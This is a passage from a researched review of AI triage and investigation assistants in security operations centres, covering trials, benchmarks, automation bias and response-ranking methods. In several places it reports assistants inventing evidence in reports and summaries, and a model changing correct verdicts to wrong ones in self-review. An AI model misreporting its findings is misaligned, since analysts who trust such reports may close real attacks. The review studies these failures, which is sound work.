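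The agent judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono planted errors for the analysts to catch. He reversed the verdict on some emails and attached a plausible explanation, often taken from a similar email. Each queue contained four malicious and 19 harmless emails with correct verdicts, one malicious email marked benign and one harmless email marked malicious. He told the analysts who saw verdicts that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its benign ones were correct.

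With the agent, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. That figure assumes the agent makes no mistakes and 11.8% of emails are malicious, as in the original 93 emails. Under what Bono calls pessimistic assumptions (20% of emails are malicious, and the agent's precision and recall are both 80%), the figure was 3.1 times.

Bono says the assumed accuracy of 80% is close to what Microsoft measured on large random samples, so it is not pessimistic. If the agent is that accurate and 11.8% of emails are malicious, the gain is fivefold. This is probably the most useful of his estimates.

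All these gains assume that analysts review only the emails flagged as malicious, as they do in the actual product. In the trial, the analysts judged all 25 emails, and Bono then counted only their time and results on the flagged ones. Much of the gain comes simply from opening fewer emails. If 11.8% of emails are malicious, an unaided analyst opens about eight and a half for each malicious one, while an analyst who sees only what a perfect agent flags opens one.

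Bono used the group that saw no verdicts to separate the two effects. About 83% of the gain came from no longer reviewing the emails marked benign, and 17% from seeing the verdicts and explanations. His summary attributes the 83% to the agent's ability to "prioritize the queue", but a reordered queue would still contain all 25 emails. The saving comes from automatic closure. When analysts reviewed everything, those with verdicts took about 50 minutes and those without took about 57, a difference that was not statistically significant. (The paper gives the times in seconds, but they add up only as minutes.)

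Accuracy improved too, though partly because of how it was calculated. Precision rose from 42% to 100% with a perfect agent, because analysts who see only malicious emails cannot flag a harmless one by mistake. Recall was 79% for unaided analysts and 88% with a perfect agent, but 70% with an agent that misses a fifth of malicious emails. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimated the drop from 79% to 70% at four percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and concluded that the productivity gains did not reduce protection. The trial is too small to support this conclusion. One of his research questions was whether recall would stay within about three points of the manual level, and his best estimate falls outside that range.

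### Whether the analysts checked

The planted errors show what people did with a wrong verdict in front of them:

| Agent's verdict | Agreed after seeing it | Reached it unaided | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% | No |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% | No |
| Benign, correct | 86% | 65% | Yes |
| Benign, wrong | 46% | 17% | Yes |

Bono concludes that analysts did not approve the agent's "malicious" verdicts without checking them. When the agent wrongly called an email malicious, they agreed about as often as unaided analysts made the same mistake, and they spent 53% more time on malicious emails than unaided analysts did.

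Neither finding is strong. Each analyst saw only one wrong malicious verdict, so the six-point difference has a 95% margin of error of roughly 19 points either way, and the trial could easily have missed a substantial tendency to defer. The extra time may reflect the order of the queue, because the flagged emails always came first, when the analysts were still learning the task and people are usually slower. The group with sorted emails but no verdicts could have settled the question, but Bono does not report its times.

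The conclusion does not hold for benign verdicts. Analysts who saw a wrong benign verdict missed 46% of those attacks, while unaided analysts missed 17%. This looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a tool's output without enough checking. The order of the emails may have contributed, since these came in a long run of harmless ones. Bono's own table contradicts the broader claim in his discussion that analysts "do not simply 'rubber stamp' agent verdicts".

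Deferring to the agent also had benefits, because most of its benign verdicts were right. In a typical queue, analysts who saw those verdicts flagged about four fewer of the 19 harmless emails (21%) and missed 0.29 more attacks. They avoided about 14 false alarms for each extra attack missed, which is worthwhile only if a missed attack does less than about 14 times as much harm as a false alarm.

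Analysts who saw a wrong benign verdict still caught 54% of the attacks, and automatic closure would have missed them all. Bono argues that people may as well not see emails with benign verdicts, since they mostly agree with those verdicts anyway. The choice depends on whether the extra catches are worth the time. Reviewing the 20 emails marked benign took about 36 minutes and caught about half an attack, so each extra catch took a little over an hour, compared with about four minutes per catch among the flagged emails.

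Analysts might use that hour better if the verdict were hidden. Unaided analysts would need about 48 minutes for the same 20 emails but would catch the planted attack 83% of the time, or just under an hour per catch. They would also wrongly flag about seven harmless emails instead of three.

Other limits apply to all the results. The study used only 11 malicious emails, all from one company, and a different 11 might have produced different error rates. The agent's real mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than a reversed verdict with a borrowed explanation. Bono also excluded 13 responses that scored below 40%: four from unaided analysts, three from those who saw verdicts and six from the third group. He says this did not change the overall findings, which is plausible given how few responses he excluded.

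### Language models that have to find the evidence

A phishing email contains most of the evidence needed to judge it. For many other alerts, a person or tool has to search the logs for evidence, and language models do much worse when they have to do that search themselves.

In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 network alerts, half of them real attacks, each with a file of the relevant traffic. GPT-5 classified 98% correctly and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 96%. In a second set of 35 alerts, which included five attacks, both models identified four of the attacks.

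In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, only the alert, and it had to decide what to look up in a working log-search system. They had replayed four days of recorded activity from a test company through that system. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from an attack.

They tried five common ways of organising the model's work. The simplest allowed up to three searches and one answer. Others let each search guide the next, took a majority vote over three investigations, or had the model review its own answer. All five missed at least 40% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70%. The simplest method did best overall and was the cheapest.

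Self-review made the model's verdicts less accurate. In one version, the model corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 right ones to wrong. In another, the model wrote and answered its own checking questions, and it corrected 25 verdicts but made 132 right ones wrong. Most of the changes in the first version were made without new evidence, with the model only reinterpreting what it had already read.

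### Why an empty search leads to a wrong verdict

A search that returns no records shows only that nothing matched that search. The model may have looked at the wrong hour, the wrong machine or a log that never recorded the event. In the NCSA break-in, the monitor raised no alert when the attacker entered the database server. A model that looked for earlier alerts on that server could have found none and taken this as a sign that the server was safe.

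GPT-4.1 often wrongly dismissed attack alerts when its searches found nothing. When each search guided the next, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts if every search came back empty, and 30.3% if at least one returned something. Across the five methods, 211 of the 602 wrong dismissals came after investigations that found no records. Some of those attacks may have been harder to investigate, but the link between empty searches and dismissal was strong in all five methods.

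Closing an alert when an investigation finds nothing can look sensible because most alerts are harmless. Such investigations led to 937 correct dismissals as well as the 211 wrong ones, so closing the alert was right 82% of the time. In a real SOC, where attacks are much rarer, that percentage would be higher and the habit even harder to notice. The model also didn't investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert than before passing it on, although nobody reviews closed alerts.

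Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA around these failures. It works in four steps:

1. An investigating model chooses up to five searches, and ordinary software runs them. The software records whether each search found something, found nothing or failed.
2. The investigator commits itself to a verdict and cites its evidence.
3. A second model, which sees the evidence but not the investigator's reasoning, challenges the verdict.
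4. A third model decides, or orders another round of searches if something important is missing. It must decide by the third round.

AIDA may close an alert only if it has positive evidence of a harmless cause or has searched thoroughly enough to justify closure. A search that finds nothing counts as a gap in the evidence. In a comparison where all methods used the same alerts and model, AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, including only 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones, while the other methods sent 8.5–14%. AIDA searched about twice as many times before closing an alert as before passing one on. Each alert took 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents, so handling the 13,800 alerts that NCSA's router leaves unblocked each day would cost roughly $1,500.

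The debate between models seems to have contributed little to catching attacks. The deciding model overturned 31 of the investigator's verdicts, all of them false alarms. It never caught an attack the investigator had missed, and it never triggered a second round. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the investigator alone caught 92.6%, the same as the full system, using about a fifth of the computing, but it raised more false alarms. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from better searches and from the instruction not to treat an empty result as proof that an alert is harmless, although the experiment did not test that instruction separately.

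The benchmark is also easier than it sounds, because two detection rules for failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that flagged every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, which is better than AIDA did. Nobody could have known in advance that this filter would work, but the team did adjust AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same attack. AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts that did not come from web scanning, including one of the two in which the attacker gained higher privileges. With unchanged instructions, it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts in a recording of a different attack, which is encouraging, though both recordings come from the same family of test data.

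### How many attacks automatic closure loses

As with filtering, a system can lose an alert without losing the attack. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, counted lost alerts and lost attacks in a simulation of a large technology company. Earlier detection stages had found 39 attacks, and language models then decided which alerts to close.

The models removed about 90% of the false positives, cutting them from 33 a day to about three. But Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small and cheap model, also closed 31 of the 59 alerts that showed an attack, which removed 17 of the 39 attacks from the queue entirely. Gemini 4, a much stronger model, closed 21 of those alerts and removed 12 attacks. The models had the events behind each alert and background on the people and machines involved, so missing evidence cannot be the whole explanation. Every event they cited was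 in the material they received, so invented evidence was not the cause either.

| Test | Model and method | Attack alerts closed | Harmless alerts sent to analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jajodia and colleagues | GPT-5, evidence supplied | 2 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Jajodia and colleagues | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, evidence supplied | 0 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Tsegai and colleagues | GPT-4.1, simplest method | 91 of 225 | 1 of 1,022 |
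| Tsegai and colleagues | GPT-4.1 with AIDA | 7 of 225 | 12 of 1,022 |
| Canale | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 31 of 59 | 4 of 49 |
| Canale | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite with closure limits | 17 of 59 | 11 of 49 |
| Canale | Gemini 4 | 21 of 59 | 5 of 49 |

The rows measure different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the models. Most of the harmless alerts in Tsegai and colleagues' test were routine, such as successful mail logins, while Canale included legitimate activity that resembles an attack. More than half of Canale's alerts were real, a much higher share than normal. With Gemini 4, the simulated SOC lost one attack for every four false alarms it avoided. A real SOC would avoid many more false alarms per lost attack, but it could still lose the same share of its attacks.

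Under the fixed closure limits in the table, the model could close an alert only if its self-reported confidence was at least 90% and the earlier stages had given the alert a risk score below 0.9. With these limits, flash-lite lost 11 attacks instead of 17, but false positives rose from 2.7 to 7.3 a day. The limits help because they stop the model from closing the highest-risk alerts, but they still rely on the model's own confidence estimate for the rest.

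Microsoft already closes alerts this way in live use. Its phishing agent, extended in preview to some alerts about cloud systems and user accounts, resolves alerts it classifies as false without waiting for an analyst. Analysts can correct the agent's verdicts on emails and choose to have it learn from the correction. But they will mostly see the alerts it left open, so their corrections are more likely to cover false alarms than attacks it wrongly closed.

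A SOC can find attacks that an agent has wrongly closed only by checking closed alerts. If an agent with 80% precision and recall triages 1,000 reported emails, 100 of them malicious, it closes 900. About 98% of those closures are correct, but 20 of the closed emails are malicious. A random sample of 45 closed emails would contain one of the 20 on average. At the pace of Bono's unaided analysts, checking that sample without seeing the agent's verdicts would take a little under two hours.

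## Assistants that gather evidence and draft reports

In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of 25 SOC practitioners, most valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis. An assistant that gathers evidence and drafts the report but leaves the verdict to an analyst fits these preferences, though it also gives the analyst the new task of checking the draft.

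### How an assistant investigates an alert

A plain chatbot can work only with the text an analyst pastes into it, while an investigating assistant can also call tools, such as a log search or a service that rates internet addresses. A common design is a loop known as ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". *LEGION* (2026), a benchmark for investigating agents, uses a version in which the model has to write down the known facts, its hypotheses and the information still needed on every turn. It then calls one or more tools, reads the results and starts again.

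Take an alert from a university SOC in July 2026. A computer on the network had contacted a web address that matched the default pattern of a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that makes a machine inside a network reachable from outside. Attackers sometimes use these tunnels to control machines, and students set them up for ordinary reasons. The SOC's assistant would handle such an alert roughly as follows:

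1. It retrieves the ticket and picks out the time, the web address and the network addresses of the two machines.
2. It looks up the outside address in threat-intelligence services.
3. It searches the SIEM for the internal machine that contacted that address at that time.
4. It checks which device held the internal address at the time, since these addresses change hands.
5. It looks up the device's registered owner.
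6. It drafts a report with an assessment, a recommendation and the supporting evidence.

A conventional script could follow this chain, but a language model can also change course when a result is unexpected and write up what it found.

Designs differ in how much freedom they give the model. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026), the model chooses from four prepared queries, can complete one free-form query and can search the logs for keywords such as "failure". Another model then judges the incident and can have the first model gather more evidence. The university's assistant can call only a fixed set of functions, and the software checks the inputs to each one.

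All of those functions are read-only. The assistant cannot disable an account, block an address or close a ticket, so a failed run wastes some time but leaves the SOC's systems unchanged. It once gave a network address to a tool that accepts only domain names, and once called a tool by a name that did not exist. Both calls failed and changed nothing. Read-only access does not protect against a convincing but wrong report, because an analyst who believes it may still close the ticket for a real attack.

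### Fourteen months in a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of an assistant in daily use. During the 14-month study, two doctoral students worked regular shifts as tier-1 analysts in the SOC of a large university. They found that they spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and waiting, and only a small part making the judgement that closed a ticket. They built an assistant, the Companion, to do the copying and pasting, and used it on their own tickets first.

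For the last four months, the Companion was available to analysts whom the SOC's managers considered experienced enough to spot its mistakes. Most were students working 10–20 hours a week. Using it was optional, and the analysts remained responsible for every ticket they closed. Banstola and colleagues analysed the 108 tickets that these analysts put through it between 29 April and 31 July 2026. Six analysts took part, and three handled 100 of the tickets.

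The researchers compared each draft with the report the analyst filed. Analysts used the draft word for word on 35 tickets and in part on 63, which together make up the reported 91% reuse rate. They wrote the other ten reports from scratch.

The headline figure is generous because it counts a report as reused if any of the draft's prose survived. Banstola and colleagues also scored how similar each final report was to its draft. Even a report written from scratch scores about 50%, since it mentions the same machines and addresses. Of the 108 reports, 59 (55%) scored at least 95%, and 28 scored below 75%. Analysts mostly kept a draft nearly whole or wrote much of the report themselves. They rarely tried to improve a draft through follow-up messages to the Companion, which they sent on only 17 tickets. They discarded the draft on 24% of those tickets, compared with 7% of the others.

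Analysts accepted the Companion's judgements less often than its wording. They reached the same verdict on 72 tickets (67%) and kept its recommendation on 74 (69%). On the 34 tickets where they did not keep the recommendation, they deleted a proposed action, such as isolating a machine, and recommended no action.

| Companion's draft verdict | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious |
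|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Most of the differences came from drafts without a firm verdict. Of the 26 uncertain drafts that analysts closed as benign, 15 concerned the Cloudflare tunnel pattern. The analysts knew that tunnels are common on a network full of students' own devices, but the Companion could not have obtained that information from any of its tools.

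In all seven outright disagreements, the Companion classified the alert as malicious and the analyst classified it as benign. The researchers considered only one of these a clear error by the Companion. In that case, a computer had contacted a harmless service that shows visitors their public IP address. The alert cited, as background, a malware sample that uses the same service, and the Companion reported the sample as though it had been on the computer. The other six were matters of judgement. Five depended on how much an outside address's clean reputation should count against a malicious signature, and in four of those the firewall had already dropped the traffic.

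The first row of the table shows that analysts closed all 38 benign drafts as benign. The alerts may all have been harmless, but nobody independently reinvestigated them, so the study cannot show whether the Companion led anyone to miss an attack. That possibility matters because wrong benign verdicts were the ones that misled people in the phishing trial.

The researchers, who had the full record of searches and results, found one case of invented evidence. The Companion named a suspicious web address that was not in the alert or in anything its tools had returned. The address looked like a real finding in the draft, and the analyst caught the error only by asking where the address had come from.

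### Why screenshots raised use

The first version of the Companion gave its lookup results as text. The text was correct, but analysts at this SOC always attach screenshots of their sources to a report, and they would not accept text alone. One insisted on repeating the lookups by hand, which cancelled the benefit. In more than four weeks, analysts used the tool on only three tickets.

From 28 May, each lookup also opened the matching web page and saved a screenshot of it. A language model can invent a plausible result, but the Companion's model produced only text, so a screenshot had to come from the source itself. An analyst could quickly confirm the result and paste the screenshot into the report, where a reviewer would expect to find it. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots on 90% of the later tickets. By the last four weeks of the record, they were using the Companion on 47.9%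 of the SOC's tickets.

Other things changed over the same months, and three tickets are too few for a reliable baseline, but the format of the reports seems to matter. In July the researchers added revised default instructions that changed only the report's layout, not how the Companion investigated. Median similarity between the draft and the final report was 69.8% under the original instructions and 94.2% under the revised ones. It reached 98.2% under instructions that analysts had written themselves, though some of that last increase may have come about because the most enthusiastic users were the most likely to write their own.

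A screenshot shows what a page contained, but not whether the page was relevant. In the malware case, the Companion looked up the sample the alert had cited. A screenshot of that page would have been genuine, but the analyst would still have had to notice that nothing linked the sample to the computer. Screenshots also cannot show a search the Companion never ran. Analysts added at least one picture of their own on 51 tickets. On 12, they identified the device or user, or supplied the contents of the traffic, because the Companion's tools had found nothing.

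### How much time the Companion saved

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the three heaviest users saved 30–50% of their time per ticket. The estimate rests on these figures:

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the Companion | Analyst's estimate for manual work | Analyst's estimate of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10–20 minutes | about half |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | about 15 minutes, up to an hour if novel | about 40% |
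| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20–30 if complex | 10 minutes a ticket |

Nobody timed the manual work, so the baseline relies on what analysts recalled in interviews before they started using the tool. But the times measured with the tool include every interruption, so they overstate the effort. For A5, the tool appears to have saved time only if most of the 19 tickets were complex.

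The users also chose whether to use the Companion and on which tickets. If they used it mainly for easy alerts, the times would have been short anyway, and people who save little time with a tool seldom become its heaviest users. These three analysts plausibly saved time, but the amount is uncertain, and it is weak evidence of what an average analyst would gain. It also excludes the months that the researchers spent building the Companion and adapting it to the SOC.

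Spending less time on each ticket does not necessarily reduce total working hours. A2 said the Companion took over the boring procedural tasks, leaving time to examine tickets in more depth.

### Checking summaries at Google

Google tested a narrower task, writing the summary for stakeholders, auditors and lawyers after the investigation was over. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) reports a study with 18 of the company's security analysts and 50 closed incidents. The study used Gemini 1.5 Flash in the second half of 2024, so its error rates are out of date, but the time and effort that analysts spent on checking are still of interest.

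In the first part, analysts compared two unlabelled summaries of the same incident, one by the model and one by a colleague. They preferred the colleague's in 61% of 211 comparisons. They found factual errors in the model's summary in 42% of cases, but criticised the facts in only 4% of the human summaries. One analyst complained of "many hallucinations" in a colleague's summary, apparently believing the model had written it. Analysts also found details missing from the model's summary in 35% of cases, which may be partly because its instructions asked for two or three sentences without technical words.

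Analysts then wrote summaries themselves, some from a blank page and some by editing the model's draft. They took 250 seconds on average with a draft and 310 without, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both times include reading up on an unfamiliar incident, which an analyst who had just handled the case would not need to do. Analysts found editing easier than starting afresh for 48% of the drafts and harder for 17%.

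The extra effort came mainly from checking facts. Analysts reported correcting at least a few errors in 59% of the drafts. One said that editing took longer than writing from scratch when the model's draft contained made-up details. Another valued writing summaries because it forced them to step back and confirm that they had followed every lead, a check that a ready-made draft can remove.

Finally, two other analysts compared the edited drafts with the summaries written at the time of each incident. They preferred the edited drafts in 77% of 150 comparisons and the originals in 11%. This comparison does not isolate the benefit of the draft, because the original writers may have been in a hurry, while the participants had nothing else to do. It would have been fairer to compare the edited drafts with the 67 summaries that the participants wrote from a blank page under the same conditions.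 Kramer and colleagues did not count how many errors remained after editing.

### What analysts asked a chatbot

The largest record of everyday use is also from an earlier period. For *LLMs in the SOC* (2025), Singh, Tariq and colleagues studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The most common requests were for help with commands (31%), writing (22%) and code (11%). Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of queries.

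Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts wanted evidence and explanation and preferred to decide for themselves. That may be true, but a simpler explanation is that the model often lacked the evidence for a verdict, so analysts had little reason to ask for one. The model had no access to the company's systems, and the rules barred analysts from pasting in confidential data.

The analysts also chose tasks that were easy to check. An analyst can compare an explanation of a command with the command itself, and can see at once whether a reworded paragraph has changed in meaning.

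Daily use of the chatbot rose from fewer than ten queries to more than 30, so some analysts evidently found it worth returning to. But one person sent about 600 of the queries, and 34 of the 45 analysts were light users. The logs don't measure speed or accuracy and can't show whether anyone saved time. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* describes a planned follow-up that will cover two years of use and include analysts' own accounts.

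An assistant can also point to evidence without proposing a verdict. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool that suggests which kinds of evidence to read and sets out the case for and against each type of attack. With its help, 13 people without SOC experience validated alerts 24% faster and improved accuracy by 21%. Trained analysts might gain less because they already know more about where to look.

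### A vendor benchmark and data from live operations

The largest experiment on investigation is the test of Dropzone AI's assistant discussed earlier under fatigue. It randomly assigned 148 people to use either the assistant or two conventional tools, AWS GuardDuty and Microsoft Sentinel. Each person investigated two simulated alerts, one about unauthorised access to cloud storage and one about failed logins. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), people with the assistant finished 45–61% faster.

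The Alliance also advertises "22–29% higher accuracy". Dropzone AI's *Beyond the Hype* specifies that this figure refers to "identifying required actions", which is a useful skill but only one part of an investigation. The accuracy scores in Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) show a smaller advantage, of 97% against 86% on the storage alert and 85% against 81% on the logins. Dropzone AI was a partner in the study, and the Alliance presented the report as a joint one in *New CSA Study Finds AI Improves Analyst Accuracy, Speed, and Consistency* (2025).

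Random assignment makes it credible that the assistant sped up these two investigations. However, the study focused on cases in which a person had to confirm a malicious finding, so someone who accepted a correct report without reading it closely would have finished early and scored well. Virtualization Review treats the two groups' equal confidence as a sign that people did not rely too much on the tool, but people can be confident in an answer they have not checked. A better test would include some wrong reports, like the reversed verdicts in the phishing trial.

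Microsoft has studied customers that adopted its AI tools. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024), now dated, used data from more than 150 organisations. They resolved incidents about 30% faster in the third month after adoption, with no significant change before then. In *Generative AI in Live Operations* (2025), Bono, Grana and colleagues linked adoption to fewer alerts per incident, fewer reopened incidents and faster classification of alerts about possible data leaks.

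These figures come from real work, but the organisations chose whether to adopt the tools. An organisation that buys an AI assistant may also be hiring analysts or tuning its detection rules, and a before-and-after comparison would credit the assistant with the effect of all these changes. Microsoft's researchers acknowledge in both papers that they cannot establish cause. The measures are also indirect. Resolution time includes the hours an incident spends waiting as well as the minutes someone works on it. A fall in reopened incidents could mean that investigations improved or that fewer people went back to look.

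### When checking takes less time than the work

An assistant saves an analyst time only if checking its work takes less time than doing the work by hand. When a draft is unusable, the analyst has to do both. Suppose an investigation takes 15 minutes by hand and the analyst rejects one draft in ten. Redoing the rejected work adds an average of 1.5 minutes a ticket, so checking has to take less than 13.5 minutes to save any time. If the analyst rejects one draft in four, the limit falls to about 11 minutes.

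That limit should be easy to meet for a report with a screenshot beside each finding, but it is harder to meet for a short summary. Google's analysts needed only about five minutes to read the material and write a summary from scratch, and a single invented detail can make an analyst check every sentence.

A readable draft may still be hard to check. Ndichu and colleagues describe LogPrompt, a system that uses a language model to interpret computer logs. Six experts rated its explanations between 4.19 and 4.50 out of 5 for usefulness and readability. In a separate test of spotting abnormal log entries, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was at most 0.45.

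Omissions usually take longer to find than false statements. An analyst can check a statement against its source, but has to know the case to notice what is missing. An analyst who ran the investigation can compare the draft with what they remember. If the Companion ran the searches, the analyst may have to repeat some of them to find a gap.

A good record of the investigation makes this easier. The Companion keeps every search and its result, and A3 said they would need to see how it reached its conclusion to trust it more. AIDA, the triage system by Tsegai and colleagues, goes further, because the model that challenges a verdict can list specific missing evidence that might change it. An analyst could then look at the most important gaps first.

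Time measurements alone cannot show whether analysts checked the drafts, because those who file them unread finish fastest. Kramer and colleagues suggest that other analysts regularly review a sample of summaries written with and without AI. For whole investigations, the reviewer would have to start from the original alert, because a reviewer who started from the draft could easily miss the same evidence the draft missed.

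## How systems propose and rank response options

Once an investigation has established what probably happened, someone has to decide how to respond. Disabling an account, isolating a computer and shutting down a service may all stop an attacker, but they disrupt very different amounts of legitimate work. Recommendation software compares the options and shows an analyst the best few, usually in four steps:

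1. List the actions available for the accounts and machines involved.
2. Estimate how much of the attack each action would stop and how much legitimate work it would disrupt.
3. Combine these estimates into a score.
4. Show the top few actions, with reasons.

An organisation can also restrict the list of response options. *REGARD* (Panigrahi, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes rules for separating actions that software may take alone from those that need a person's confirmation and those it must never take.

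Roy and Singh (2026), in *AgentSOC*, work through a small example. An attacker has phished a finance employee's password, logged in to a workstation and requested access to a database server that the employee has never used. The software scores three responses as 0.7 × containment − 0.3 × business impact:

| Action | Containment | Business impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the workstation | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.599 |
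| Disable the employee's account | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.498 |
| Keep monitoring | 0.15 | 0 | 0.105 |

The software therefore recommends isolating the workstation. The choice of weights hardly matters here, because isolation scores better than disabling the account on both measures, and monitoring would rank first only if business impact had more than five times the weight of containment. The result depends almost entirely on the estimates, and Roy and Singh used simple heuristics for business impact. The containment estimates also look doubtful. The attacker has the password and may be able to use it from another computer, so disabling the account could easily stop more of the attack than isolating one workstation.

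The score also leaves out the probability that there is an attack at all. The software ruled out a harmless misconfiguration because its model of the network listed no service or scheduled task for that user, but a gap in the records could also explain why none was listed. GPT-4.1 made a similar mistake in the triage tests when it treated empty searches as evidence, although there the mistake led it to dismiss real attacks.

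### When an action is worth taking

A better score includes that probability. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, B the loss that an action averts if it is real, and D the disruption the action causes if it is not. Acting gains B with probability p and costs D with probability 1 − p, so it is worthwhile on average if

p × B > (1 − p) × D, or equivalently p > D ÷ (B + D).

The earlier threshold for investigating an alert has the same form. Suppose that B is $90,000 for each of three actions:

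| Action | Disruption if there is no attack (D) | Calculation | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable one account | $600 | 600 ÷ 90,600 | 0.7% |
| Isolate a shared server | $60,000 | 60,000 ÷ 150,000 | 40% |
| Take a main service offline | $600,000 | 600,000 ÷ 690,000 | 87% |

A SOC should disable the account on a faint suspicion, but it should be nearly certain before it takes the service offline.

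B has to be a net figure, because an action disrupts work even when the attack is real. Taking the service offline would have to prevent $690,000 of damage to leave a net benefit of $90,000. An analyst who entered the full $690,000 as B would get a threshold of 47% instead of 87%.

The threshold only compares an action with doing nothing. To rank several actions, the software has to calculate the expected gain of each, which is p × B − (1 − p) × D. For example, if the attacker has a second way in, disabling the account might avert only $20,000, while isolating the server still averts $90,000. Disabling the account is then worthwhile when p is above 2.9%. Isolating the server becomes worthwhile above 40%, but disabling the account has the higher expected gain until p reaches 46%.

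This calculation assumes the analyst must act now or not at all. In practice, the analyst can also wait for more evidence or ask a colleague, which may improve the estimate of p but gives the attacker more time.

### Learning from past responses

Some systems recommend whatever analysts did in similar cases instead of estimating costs. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes an early large-scale example, Copilot Guided Response, which Microsoft launched in April 2024. It could recommend three actions: containing a user account, isolating a computer and stopping a virtual machine.

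Microsoft retrained the underlying model every week on alerts for which customers had taken one of these actions. The model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs included the detector, the severity and the organisation, so it could learn that one SOC isolates computers more readily than another. The product showed a recommendation only when the model's confidence was high enough for about 90% of such recommendations to be correct. Separate rules then identified the account or machine to act on. Analysts could also see up to five similar incidents from their own organisation's past 180 days.

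On alerts kept out of training, the model scored 0.99 out of 1 on macro-F1, which averages the F1 score across the actions. Freitas and Gharib attribute this partly to the simplicity of the task. About 85% of the recorded actions were account containments, so a program that always recommended containing the account would have matched the analysts that often. Its macro-F1 would have been much lower, though, because it would have missed all the rarer actions.

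A more serious limitation is that the test included only alerts on which an analyst had acted, so it shows that the model can predict which of three actions the analyst took, but not whether any action was justified. In live use, analysts took no action on most alerts. Some alerts needed a response that the model could not recommend, and its coverage averaged 62%.

The 90% figure measures how often the model agrees with past analysts, who may have acted on a false alarm, so it is also not the p in the threshold rule. Freitas and Gharib argue that fully automatic response needs very high confidence, such as 99%, to avoid disabling critical systems. That threshold may be sensible for a main service, but it is far too strict for an account that costs $600 to disable by mistake.

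Records of past responses are also scarce. Microsoft's public dataset from this project contains 1.6 million alerts, but only 26,000 of them (1.6%) have a recorded response. By 2026, some of the same researchers had built Microsoft's incident ranking using a method that did not learn from analysts' decisions. Freitas and colleagues say they wanted to avoid depending on "sparse or biased operational signals". Their system ranks incidents and does not recommend responses, but sparse or biased records are a problem for both tasks.

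Newer systems give a language model information about past cases. *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* (2026) describes one that stores earlier resolutions and analysts' guidelines in a searchable database and uses them to write recommendations. It can offer a much wider range of advice than three fixed actions. Its recommendations scored 8.70 for overall quality, the highest of the systems compared, on a measure combining correctness, clarity, relevance and actionability. In one example, both the analyst and the system dismissed an alert because it involved a single network flow with no sign of compromise. This agreement is encouraging, but a system that draws on analysts' notes will tend to agree with analysts even when they are wrong.

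### Planning on a model of the network

A planner can work without past responses if it has a model of the network. In *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response*, Booker and Musman (2020) treat defence as a game in which the defender cannot see the attacker's position and has to infer it from unreliable sensors. The planner assigns a probability to each possible state of the network, simulates moves by both sides and chooses the action with the highest expected total score.

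Their smallest example has four machines: two targets and an intermediate machine in front of each. The attacker starts outside these four and has to get through an intermediate machine to reach a target. The defender gains 10 points for every turn without a compromised target and loses 800 if a target is compromised. The defender also loses 30 points for resetting one intermediate machine, or 50 for resetting everything. If resetting one intermediate machine were certain to prevent a compromise, it would be worthwhile whenever the probability of a compromise without it exceeded 30 ÷ 800, or about 4%.

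A planner can sometimes improve on this simple rule by waiting. In one version of the problem, the sensors gave false alarms 10% of the time and the attacker did nothing on 90% of turns, so the defender often had time to collect more readings before acting. The best strategy included a long chain of "if the sensors show this, do that" steps. Some strategies for this kind of problem had more than 100,000 decision points, so for realistic networks Booker and Musman have the planner look ahead from the current situation and sample only some possible futures.

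Considering the attacker's next move can change which action comes first. In a larger example, an attacker steals a password and uses it to reach a file server. The sensors miss the theft but detect the move to the server. If the planner can only restore the server, it does that, and the attacker can log in again. If it can also disable the account, it chooses that instead, provided the penalty it assigns to disabling accounts is not too high. AgentSOC made a different recommendation in a similar case, where its score did not account for the attacker's next move.

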